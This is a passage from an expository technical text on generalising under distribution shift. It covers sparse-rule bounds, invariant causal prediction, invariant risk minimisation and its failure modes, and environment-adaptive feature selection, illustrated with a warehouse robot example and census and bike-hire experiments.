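The term $k\log n$ comes from not knowing which features matter. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose $k$ features from $n$, and each choice gives its own set of rules. Aaronson and colleagues show that combining $M$ sets, each with VC dimension at most $d$, gives a set with VC dimension at most $4d+10\ln M$. The number of choices therefore affects the bound only through its logarithm, which is at most $k\log n$. When the pool grows from 100 features to a million, $k\log n$ triples.

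Suppose every column is a yes-or-no property and the true rule uses two of them. There are 16 possible rules for each pair of columns, so 100 columns give 4,950 pairs and 79,200 rules. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of trips has a chance of at most $0.95^m$ of matching $m$ random trips. After 279 trips, the chance that any such rule still matches every trip is below 5%. With a million columns there are about eight trillion rules, but 638 trips give the same guarantee.

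These figures are less impressive for a reliable robot. If it drops one box in 1,000, the rule "boxes never fall" is wrong on only 0.1% of trips, so it meets an $\epsilon$ of 5% without predicting any failures. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05% and a million columns, the engineer needs about 65,000 trips, in which the robot would drop about 65 boxes.

The theorem guarantees that the data are sufficient to find the rule, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find it. The computation needed does not shrink to a logarithm of the number of features. A search through every set of three features from a million would examine about $1.7\times10^{17}$ sets.

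### Why both rules' features have to match

The proof has three steps. First, classic learning theory shows that with enough examples, every $k$-sparse rule that fits them all is nearly always right on new examples from the same source. Second, whether $h$ and $f$ disagree about a situation depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Third, if each combination of those features is as common in the new environment as in training, $h$ and $f$ disagree exactly as often in both.

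A learned rule can fail when conditions change even if the features of the true rule behave as before. Aaronson and colleagues give a two-feature version of the red pixel puzzle. The true answer is $x_1$, and the learned rule is "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$", which reverses the answer when $x_2$ is 1. If $x_2$ is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout testing, the learned rule is always right in training and always wrong in testing.

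It is also not enough for each feature on its own to stay equally common, because the relationship between features can change. Suppose a simpler robot drops a box exactly when the floor is wet. In the first warehouse, 20% of trips cross wet floors, and these are also the only trips that pass blue walls. The rule "the box falls near a blue wall" fits every trip. In the second warehouse, wet floors and blue walls each still occur on 20% of trips, but they are now unrelated. The rule's error rate rises from zero to 32%. The floor is dry on 80% of the trips the rule marks as dangerous, and the rule misses 80% of the drops.

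Conditions seldom match exactly, so Aaronson and colleagues also cover partial overlap. They use a *weight ratio* from earlier work on adapting models to new data. Write $A$ for the features that $f$ or $h$ uses, and $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}'_A$ for how often their combinations occur in training and in the new environment. The ratio is

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\ \mathcal{D}'_A(E)\ge\epsilon}\ \frac{\mathcal{D}_A(E)}{\mathcal{D}'_A(E)}$$

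For every set of combinations that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the new environment, the engineer divides the set's share of the training situations by its share of the new environment. If the smallest of these ratios is at least $r$, a rule that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of new situations was wrong on at least a share $r\epsilon$ of the training situations. The engineer can therefore get the same guarantee by collecting a little more than $1/r$ times as many examples.

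Suppose the learned rule and the true rule both depend only on whether the floor is wet, and wet floors rise from 2% of trips to 20%. The ratio is then 0.1, and the 638 trips in the example above become about 6,500. If a common combination in the new building never occurred in training, as happens for the rule that uses the red pixel, the ratio is zero and no amount of data from the old building is enough.

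### Outcomes that no rule predicts exactly

Real robots carry most boxes safely over wet floors and drop a few on dry ones. For data like these, Aaronson and colleagues give a bound on the $k$-sparse rule that makes the fewest errors in training:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h)\le\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error that any $k$-sparse rule can achieve, and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training error and new error for any single rule. The number of examples now grows as $1/(r\epsilon)^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

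This version offers much less to someone looking for failure regions. In the log of 1,000 trips where red boxes seemed dangerous, the rule "the box falls if the floor is wet" is wrong on 16% of trips, because most boxes that cross a wet floor don't fall. "Boxes never fall" is wrong on only 8%, so it is the better rule by this measure, although it identifies no danger. The bound is also loose. In a second warehouse with identical conditions, $\mathrm{opt}$ is 8% and $\lambda$ is 16%, so the bound is 24% plus $\epsilon$, three times the 8% error of "boxes never fall". A useful failure predictor estimates the probability of a drop, but the theorem covers only yes-or-no answers.

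### Rules that depend on a mixture of columns

The number of features a rule uses depends on how the data is represented. Suppose the robot slips when the average of 50 moisture sensors is high. The rule for predicting slips uses 50 columns, though it depends only on their average. The correct rule for recognizing cats uses thousands of pixels, so adding the top-left pixel hardly makes it less sparse.

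Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*. Computer scientists call a function that depends on few of its inputs a junta. A $k$-subspace junta depends on only $k$ weighted sums of the inputs:

$$f(x)=g(Wx)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with $k$ rows and $n$ columns. The moisture rule is a 1-subspace junta. It gives equal weight to the 50 sensors and zero weight to everything else. The first layer of a neural network also computes weighted sums like these. The new environment now has to match the training data on the weighted sums that either rule uses, and on combinations of those sums.

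This freedom makes the VC dimension grow much faster with the number of columns, $n$. For a broad class of subspace juntas, which includes networks built from common simple units, the bound on the VC dimension grows in proportion to $kn$. Aaronson and colleagues show that growth in proportion to $n$ is unavoidable. When the pool grows from 100 columns to a million, the bound rises about 10,000-fold, compared with threefold for $k$-sparse rules.

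Without some limit on $g$, there is no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which $g$ is a fixed function that returns "yes" when the whole-number part of its input is odd. A learner that can choose the direction of the weights can then fit any labels on any number of points placed at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis. It does this by picking an angle whose cosine has the labels as its binary digits.

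Besides the experiments with feature lists, there is theoretical evidence that it matters which columns the learner starts with. A *rotation* replaces the columns with mixtures of them but preserves the distances between trips. An algorithm is *rotation-invariant* if rotating the training and test data together leaves its predictions unchanged. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies outcomes like drops, where a few of the $d$ columns determine the probability of a "yes" but the log records only what happened. Every rotation-invariant algorithm, including ordinary logistic regression trained by gradient descent, has an excess error of at least the order of $(d-1)/n$, where $n$ is now the number of examples. If the programmer writes each weight as a product of two numbers and trains both, the same training procedure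 achieves an excess error of the order of $s\log d/n$, where $s$ is the number of relevant columns. With 1,000 columns of which three matter, the first expression is about 50 times the second, ignoring constants.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that a rotation-invariant algorithm has to be equally good at finding every rotated version of the true rule, and most of these versions use all the columns. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports a similar, older result. With the Lasso penalty, the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, while for any rotation-invariant algorithm it grows at least linearly in the worst case. A learner that treats the given columns as special can therefore need far less data, provided that the real causes are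 among those columns.

### What the theorem leaves open

Goodman anticipated the objection that "grue" is more complicated than "green". If "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Likewise, if a log has one column for "grue" and one for the date, "green" is the rule that needs two features. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume that we observe the world through certain distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. That assumption is plausible for senses shaped by evolution, but for a warehouse log its plausibility depends on which columns the engineer chose.

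The theorem also applies to every sparse rule that fits the data, so it does not identify the true one. "The box falls near a blue wall" and "the box falls if the floor is wet" both fit every trip in the first warehouse. Each uses one feature, so Occam's razor does not favor either, and more trips in the same building will not show which is right. The guarantee holds for both rules, but in different new buildings. The wet-floor rule works wherever the robot meets both wet and dry floors often enough to resemble the training data, while the blue-wall rule works only where water and blue walls still occur together.

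An engineer can check only part of the theorem's condition, because they know which features the learned rule uses but not which ones the true rule uses. If nobody recorded the state of the floor, the true rule is not among the candidates. The version for imperfect rules still applies, but every rule based on the recorded columns may do badly in the new building. In that case $\lambda$ is large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

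Sparsity makes the remaining work manageable. Two $k$-sparse rules use at most $2k$ features in total, so with $k=3$ the two buildings need to match on at most six features. A rule that uses 700 features could fail if any of them changed. The engineer can also list the short rules that fit the log and look for trips where their predictions differ, such as one through a wet aisle with grey walls. A few test runs there would be enough to reject the blue-wall rule. Data from several warehouses can sometimes rule it out without an experiment.

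### Predicting incomes in Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on US census data from 2024. They trained models on people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on people in Texas. Restricting the data to 30 common occupations left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. The models could use 711 columns, 287 of which came from the features researchers normally use for this task. Each model was a logistic regression with the Lasso's penalty, set at one of 17 strengths, and used between 8 columns and nearly all of them. The accuracies below weight both income groups equally and are averaged over five random splits of the California data.

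| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns, far fewer than the model could use but many more than the minimum. Accuracy on held-out Californians showed almost no sign of the decline in Texas as more columns were added. Models with more than about 100 columns also began to use columns whose values differed more between the two states, as the theory suggests.

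This supports the theory only weakly. Aaronson and colleagues compared the states one column at a time, but the theorem concerns combinations of columns. Nobody knows which features the true rule uses, either. They call the result an association. The number of columns also can't explain the whole drop, because between the last two rows of the table the model gained only about 30 columns but lost 5.6 points. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which may have caused much of the drop. An engineer who chose the model that did best on held-out Californians would have used about 449 columns and lost only 0.6 points compared with the best model for Texas.

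Removing too many features also does harm. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt examined 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education and similar subjects. For each task, they selected the features that most clearly cause the outcome (4 of 23 for income). In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were more accurate than models restricted to these causes, both in the original environment and in new ones. Features that the outcome causes can also help. For example, diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, so blood pressure helps predict who has diabetes.

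This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a short list of features that omits some real causes may not be enough for an accurate rule. But it shows that a model with fewer features is not automatically safer. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, conditions had to change a great deal before the models based on causes outperformed the others.

### When irrelevant features help

In some situations, a predictor even has to use mostly irrelevant features to be accurate. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, studied data with two equally common classes and many yes-or-no variables. A few variables are weakly relevant, and each matches the class with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$ (or fails to match it that often, which is just as informative). The others match it half the time, by chance. Given the class, all the variables are independent of each other.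 The training and test examples come from the same distribution.

In their simulation, 1,000 of 100,000 variables were relevant, with $\gamma=0.1$, and the learner was trained on only 100 examples. It kept every variable, or its opposite, that matched the class in more than a chosen share of the examples, then took a majority vote. In each of three runs, the most accurate vote consisted overwhelmingly of irrelevant variables and was right more than 90% of the time. Votes in which fewer than a quarter of the variables were irrelevant were far less accurate.

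A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the learner keeps every variable that matches in at least 60 of the 100 examples. About 540 relevant variables pass, along with about 5,600 irrelevant ones that match by chance. Each relevant variable is right 60% of the time, so together they add about 54 correct votes beyond an even split. The irrelevant votes mostly cancel out, and chance typically shifts the total by only about 39 votes, so the majority is right about 92% of the time. Requiring 70 matches removes nearly all the irrelevant variables but also nearly all the relevant ones, leaving about 8 and 25 respectively. The surplus of correct votes falls to 2.5, chance typically shifts the total by 2.8, and accuracy drops to about 80%.

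Helmbold and Long proved that a vote of $n$ such variables, $k$ of them relevant, is wrong with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\gamma^2k^2}{n}\right)$$

The number of relevant variables is squared and the total number is not, so doubling the relevant variables offsets quadrupling the total. They also proved a lower bound on the error of any selective algorithm. Suppose that, on average, at least a share $\lambda$ of the variables an algorithm uses are relevant (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one above). As the clues become weaker and more numerous in a particular way, the algorithm's error stays at about $\lambda/4$ or higher, while the error of the inclusive vote goes to zero. If at least half the variables it uses are relevant on average, the algorithm is wrong at least about one time in eight.

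The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Aaronson and colleagues assume that a few features determine the outcome and that there are enough examples to rule out most wrong rules. In Helmbold and Long's simulation, a thousand features each contribute a little, and 100 examples are too few to establish whether any one of them is relevant. A robot with a single fault, such as slipping on wet floors, resembles the first case, while a disease that slightly changes the activity of hundreds of genes is closer to the second.

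The inclusive vote also depends on test examples that resemble the training data. Its irrelevant votes cancel only while they remain independent, and Helmbold and Long note that a large group of identical irrelevant variables would outvote the relevant ones. They extend their bound to variables that each depend on a limited number of others, but the bound weakens as that number grows. Suppose the robot moves to a building where 110 of the 5,600 irrelevant columns, or 2%, take fixed values that all count as votes for a drop. This would be enough to cancel the surplus of 54 votes on safe trips, and the predictor would mark about half of the safe trips there as dangerous.

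Sparsity can increase error even when only a few features matter, if the rule has to fit noisy training data exactly. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) shows this for linear rules. A sparse rule has to absorb all the noise in a few weights, while a dense one can spread it over many columns that hardly vary. In one case with $n$ examples, $n^2$ columns and five real features, the excess error of the dense rule shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, and that of the sparse rule no faster than $1/\log^2 n$. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives a more extreme example with no real features, in which the error of the rule with the smallest total weight can grow without limit. These "sparse" rules can use as many columns as there are examples. A rule limited to three or four columns can't fit a long noisy log exactly, so this problem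 doesn't arise for the rules in the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues.

The inclusive vote has another drawback for anyone who wants to know where a robot fails, and not only how often. Helmbold and Long warn that accurate predictions do not show that the variables behind them are relevant. In the example with a threshold of 60 matches, the predictor is right 92% of the time, but about 91% of the columns it uses have nothing to do with the outcome. An engineer who treated every column it uses as a cause would end up with more than 5,000 false failure regions.

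## What data from several environments can reveal

In the first warehouse, a rule based on wet floors and a rule based on blue walls both predicted every drop. More trips in that building could not separate the two rules, but trips in a second building might. If the robot slips on water, wet floors should cause drops at about the same rate in both buildings, whereas the link between drops and blue walls depends on which walls happen to be blue. A feature that causes the outcome tends to keep its relation to the outcome across environments, while a spuriously correlated feature often doesn't. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues needs only one environment, but it doesn't identify the true rule. Methods that compare environments try to identify it.

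### Testing every subset of features

The best-known method of this kind is *invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They assume that some set of features $S^*$ determines the outcome in the same way in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*},\, \varepsilon^e)$$

The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ stay the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the features in $S^*$, but the features may change in any way. The direct causes of the outcome form such a set if nothing interferes with the outcome itself. In the warehouse, this condition requires both buildings to use the same model of robot. The basic version of the method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences the outcome.

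The algorithm has three steps.

1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty one, and test whether the outcome has the same relation to that subset in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the features that appear in every surviving subset.

Peters and colleagues suggest fitting one regression to all the data and testing whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

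We can add 1,000 trips from a second warehouse to the earlier log of 1,000 trips, in which red boxes mostly came through the wet loading bay. In the second warehouse, 400 trips cross wet floors, and red boxes are no more common on wet floors than on dry ones.

| Features in the subset | Drop rate, first warehouse | Drop rate, second warehouse | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 13.5% | No |
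| Colour | Red 21%, others 4% | Red 13.5%, others 13.5% | No |
| Floor | Wet 30%, dry 2.5% | Wet 30%, dry 2.5% | Yes |
| Floor and colour | Wet 30%, dry 2.5%, for any colour | Wet 30%, dry 2.5%, for any colour | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and the floor is the only feature they share. The third step matters because adding a useless feature to a subset that contains a real cause can leave the relation unchanged.

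If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, there is a probability of at least 95% that every reported feature belongs to $S^*$. The reported features are those common to every subset that passes its test, so if $S^*$ passes, they all belong to it. The guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so no correction for the number of subsets is necessary.

The method often identifies no causes. Suppose wet floors were as common in the second warehouse as in the first. The overall drop rate would be 8% in both, so the empty subset would pass. No feature can belong to every surviving subset when one of them is empty, so the method would identify no causes. The same happens with a single environment, because there is no other environment to compare it with. With unlimited data, adding environments could lengthen the list of causes the method finds but never shorten it.

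If nobody recorded the state of the floor, only the first two rows of the table remain, and both fail. The engineer still learns that a cause is missing or that the robots differ, which she could not have learned from the first log alone.

An engineer with one log can sometimes split it into environments, for example by month. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the outcome has no effect on the variable used for the split. Splitting by whether the trip ended late would violate this condition, because a dropped box delays the robot. A random split meets the condition but doesn't help, because both halves come from the same environment.

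The number of subsets doubles with each column, from 1,024 for ten columns to more than $10^{30}$ for 100. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether any non-empty stable subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relations and perfectly known correlations. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They contrast this with sparsity, for which the Lasso gives decent predictions quickly under mild conditions.

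Their own method gives up some generality for speed. It penalizes each column separately, with a larger penalty for columns whose inclusion could make predictions vary more between environments. With no penalty, the result is the most predictive linear rule, and with a large enough penalty, under additional assumptions about the columns, it is the causal one. The engineer can also choose any penalty strength in between.

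### Learning the features as well

Testing subsets makes sense for a log whose columns mean something. It makes little sense for a photograph, because no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for such data, learns a *representation* $\Phi$, a function that computes new features from the raw input, together with a classifier $w$ that turns those features into a prediction:

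$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, so the sum on the left is the usual training error. The condition on the right requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features that $\Phi$ computes. Suppose 80% of cows stand on green in one country and 90% in another, while 20% and 10% of camels do. If $\Phi$ encodes only the background, the best estimate of the probability that an animal on green is a cow is 80% in the first country and 90% in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so the condition rules out this representation.

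Each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a simpler version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the error in an environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. When it is zero, no small rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error in that environment. The penalty is zero if this holds in every environment. A larger weight $\lambda$ allows more training error in exchange for a smaller penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. With one environment, the original condition has no effect either, because, as *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out, it only requires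 the lowest error on the training data.

A simpler idea would be to minimise the error in the worst environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors in each environment. Their example of the problem has a cause, an outcome and a consequence of the outcome. The best prediction from the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in both training environments. The best prediction from both features gives the consequence a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. A predictor that minimises any weighted average of the two errors therefore relies heavily on the consequence, and fails badly wherever something other than the outcome changes the consequence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that worst-case training can't protect a difficult group that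 is absent from the training data.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a problem they designed so that ordinary training would fail. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that reads every digit perfectly matches the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to its resulting label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

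| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A rule based only on colour would score 85% in training, so the ordinary model relied mostly on colour, even though that rule would score only 10% in the test. Beating 85% in training required memorising some of the random labels. IRM came within about six points of the model that never saw colour, although the only evidence in its training data that colour was the distractor was the difference between colour's error rates in the two environments, 10% and 20%.

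The comparison favoured IRM, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which an engineer preparing for an unknown building can't do. With randomly drawn settings, IRM still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But when Kamath and colleagues chose among the trained networks using only the training environments, the chosen network did notably worse in the test than a model that favours neither label.

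### How many environments are enough

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one distractor, but real images have many features whose link to the label varies between environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) call these features *environmental*. In their model, features follow normal distributions, the inputs are linear mixtures of them, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. The best solution of the IRM problem then ignores the environmental features if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

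For example, suppose that wall brightness and air temperature are both distractors, independent of each other among trips with a drop and among safe trips, and equally variable in every building. In the first building, average brightness is 0.3 units higher on trips with a drop, and average temperature is 0.1 units higher. In the second building, the numbers are reversed. Neither distractor is stable, but their sum is 0.4 units higher on trips with a drop in both buildings. A classifier based on the sum works equally well in each, so it meets the IRM condition, and adding the sum to the real causes lowers the training error. If both differences were 0.1 in a third building, the sum would differ by only 0.2 there, and no other mixture of the two distractors would differ by the same amount in all three buildings.

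Each new environment thus removes one way of combining distractors into something that looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real data to have far more environmental features than environments. In that case, if the environmental features are informative enough, a predictor that uses *only* those features can meet the IRM condition and still have a lower training error than the best predictor that ignores them. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues generally requires more environments, about $d-r+d/r$ for $d$ input columns and a representation with $r$ dimensions. For 100 columns and ten dimensions, that is 100 environments. They also report that two environments are often enough in practice.

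When the inputs are not linear mixtures, the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores environmental features in the neighbourhood of each training environment but uses them everywhere else. It matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary model, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it is nearly always wrong. The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Still, an engineer can't take a small penalty as evidence that the predictor will work in a very different building.

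### What the penalty overlooks

Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the failures in the linear case to having too few environments. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments doesn't fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, the digit's class and the colour. In their example, the digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. They compared ordinary training, IRMv1 with its penalty strictly enforced, and a predictor that meets the original IRM condition. Outputs range from −1 to 1, and the table shows how strongly each predictor favours the label that the digit indicates.

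| | Ordinary training | Strict IRMv1 | True invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when colour agrees with the digit | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Output when colour disagrees | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Strict IRMv1 depends on colour more than ordinary training does. Kamath and colleagues show that it picks the same predictor no matter how many environments are added in which the colour matches the label more than 72% of the time. This happens because the penalty measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. Here, the outputs are slightly overconfident when colour and digit agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel exactly. True invariance would require the right confidence in each case.

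All three predictors still choose the label the digit indicates, so each is right on 90% of the test images. They differ only in their confidence, but operators act on a failure predictor's confidence. An output of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 98%, but in the test environment, when colour and digit agree, the digit is right only half the time.

Kamath and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in neural networks trained on coloured images with these proportions. IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, rather than worse. The failure became clearer when a network processed the digit and the colour separately.

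The original condition has better properties in theory. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary smoothly enough, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor invariant across all of them. But this result requires knowing the probabilities exactly. In samples, every correlation is slightly off, so very likely no useful predictor meets the condition exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in a solvable example by at most half a percentage point, strict IRMv1 produced a predictor that always outputs zero.

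With a limited set of environments, the invariance penalty can also suppress minor features whose relation to the outcome is stable, a problem *DivIL* (2025) calls *over-invariance*. A failure predictor that lost such a feature would miss a failure region. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that training can also keep a spurious feature, because the feature looks invariant if the environments don't vary the right things. If every warehouse has a blue loading bay with a leaking door, comparing warehouses will not reveal that the paint is harmless.

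These results count against particular objectives and small collections of environments more than against the idea itself. Lopez-Paz, one of the four researchers who proposed IRM, defends the idea in its broadest form in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations. For example, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval of relativity does not. Lopez-Paz concludes that more data from the same source may only reinforce a bias, and that researchers should judge a statement by whether it survives changes of environment. This argument gives researchers a goal but doesn't reduce the number of warehouses an engineer needs.

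### When a distractor is worth keeping

Even a perfect method for finding stable features could make predictions worse. Gu and colleagues use the example of classifying pictures of cows, usually on grass, and camels, usually on sand. If the usual background appears in 95% of the pictures in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant method ignores the background because its reliability varies. This is the right choice if every animal in a new environment stands on the wrong background, but it may discard useful information if more than half stand on the usual one.

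The loss is greatest when the data omit a real cause. Suppose nobody recorded water on the floor, but the log includes readings from a humidity sensor on the wall. Humidity doesn't make the robot slip, so it is a distractor, but it is also the predictor's only sign of water. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, call such a feature a *proxy* and argue that proxies help explain Nastl and Hardt's finding that models restricted to causal features often do worse than models that use every feature. Zuo and Wang also cite work arguing that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact.

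In the paper's main example, the outcome is the sum of an unrecorded cause $C_1$, a recorded cause $C_2$ and random noise. The proxy $X$ is $C_1$ minus $C_2$, plus random noise of its own. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone has a mean squared error of 2. Adding $X$ reduces it to 1.5, because $X$ and $C_2$ together give information about $C_1$. If the sensor becomes noisier in a new building and the predictor stays the same, the proxy becomes less useful. It no longer helps when the extra noise has a variance of 2, and at a variance of 4 it raises the error from 2 to 2.5. If instead the average of $C_1$ shifts, as it would in a wetter building, the proxy helps more than it did before.

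No fixed choice of features is therefore best everywhere. Comparing environments for stability doesn't settle the choice either, because if the average of $C_1$ differs between the training environments, no subset of the recorded features has a stable relation to the outcome, not even the recorded cause.

A useful proxy can predict failures without causing them. An engineer can be right to keep humidity in the predictor, but installing a dehumidifier won't reduce drops if the floor stays wet.

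### Choosing features for each new environment

Zuo and Wang's solution, *environment-adaptive covariate selection* (EACS), chooses which features to use in a new environment based on feature readings collected there. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input feature.) It needs no outcomes from the new environment, so an engineer could apply it after a robot's first rounds of a building, before the robot has dropped anything. The version for small numbers of features works as follows.

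1. Choose a list of candidate subsets and fit one predictor for each, using the pooled data from all training environments.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their variability and the correlations between them.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, that takes the summary of an environment and picks the predictor with the lowest expected error there.
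5. In a new environment, compute the same summary and use the predictor that the selector picks, or a weighted average of several.

In the example above, extra noise in the proxy raises its variance and weakens its correlation with $C_2$. The selector can learn to drop the proxy when this pattern appears, even without information about which features are causes.

Zuo and Wang prove a bound on how much worse the learned selector $\hat g$ is than the best selector $g$ of the kind they search. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

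$$S(\hat g)-\inf_{g} S(g)\ \le\ 4r_m+2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}+2a_n+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

$S$ is the expected squared error in a new environment, $m$ is the number of training environments and $B$ is the largest possible squared error. The term $r_m$ grows with the flexibility of the selectors and predictors, $a_n$ reflects the limited number of observations in each environment, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is zero if the search finds the best selector for the training data. The theorem assumes that the new environment comes from the same random source as the training environments. With $\delta=5\%$, the second term alone is $0.55B$ for 20 environments and $0.10B$ for 584. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a company with a handful of warehouses, though the method may still work there.

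The bound also compares the selector only with other selectors that use the same summaries, and in some cases no summary is good enough. Suppose the humidity readings vary more in the new building than in the old ones. The amount of water may vary more, which makes the sensor more informative, or the sensor may be faulty. In Zuo and Wang's example, adding noise to $C_1$ and adding the same amount to $X$ produce identical distributions of the recorded features. With enough noise, keeping the proxy is better in the first case and dropping it is better in the second. No method that uses only unlabelled features can choose correctly in both cases, but a few recorded outcomes or an inspection of the sensor could distinguish them.

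In simulations without this ambiguity, EACS usually had lower error than either fixed choice of features. When environments or observations were few and outcomes were noisy, it did worse than always keeping the proxy. It also can't learn to drop a proxy that stayed reliable in every training environment.

Zuo and Wang also compared EACS with a more flexible method, a *contextual predictor*, which adjusts every feature's weight according to the summary. In the basic simulation, the contextual predictor was more accurate, with a squared error of 1.81 against 2.11 for EACS. When they added eight irrelevant features, its error rose to 3.02, while that of EACS rose only to 2.15. The contextual predictor had to learn from a limited number of environments how to adjust weights that did not need to change.

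Their first real dataset contains 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. They treated each of 730 days as an environment and predicted a transformed count from four weather measurements. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 35.08, EACS 33.78 and the contextual predictor 30.37. Invariant causal prediction selected no features, so it predicted the same number for every hour and had an error of 47.44. Demand probably depends on much besides weather, such as whether the day is a holiday, which would leave invariant causal prediction with no stable relationship to find.

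EACS barely improved on ordinary regression on census data, where the task was to predict the logarithm of a person's income and each state was an environment. Its error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for ordinary regression, and this difference is small relative to the variation between groups of states. Both adaptive methods had learned their own summaries of each state. When Zuo and Wang substituted a fixed summary, the error of EACS rose only to 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's error nearly doubled, to 1.1792. Most of that increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

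## Image classifiers trained with planted backgrounds and colours

Researchers who work with images can plant a distractor themselves, as Arjovsky and colleagues did when they coloured handwritten digits. They then know which feature is the distractor, whereas nobody knows for certain which columns of a census file are distractors for predicting income. The researchers decide how often the distractor matches the label in training, break the match in testing, and measure how far accuracy falls.

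### The Waterbirds dataset

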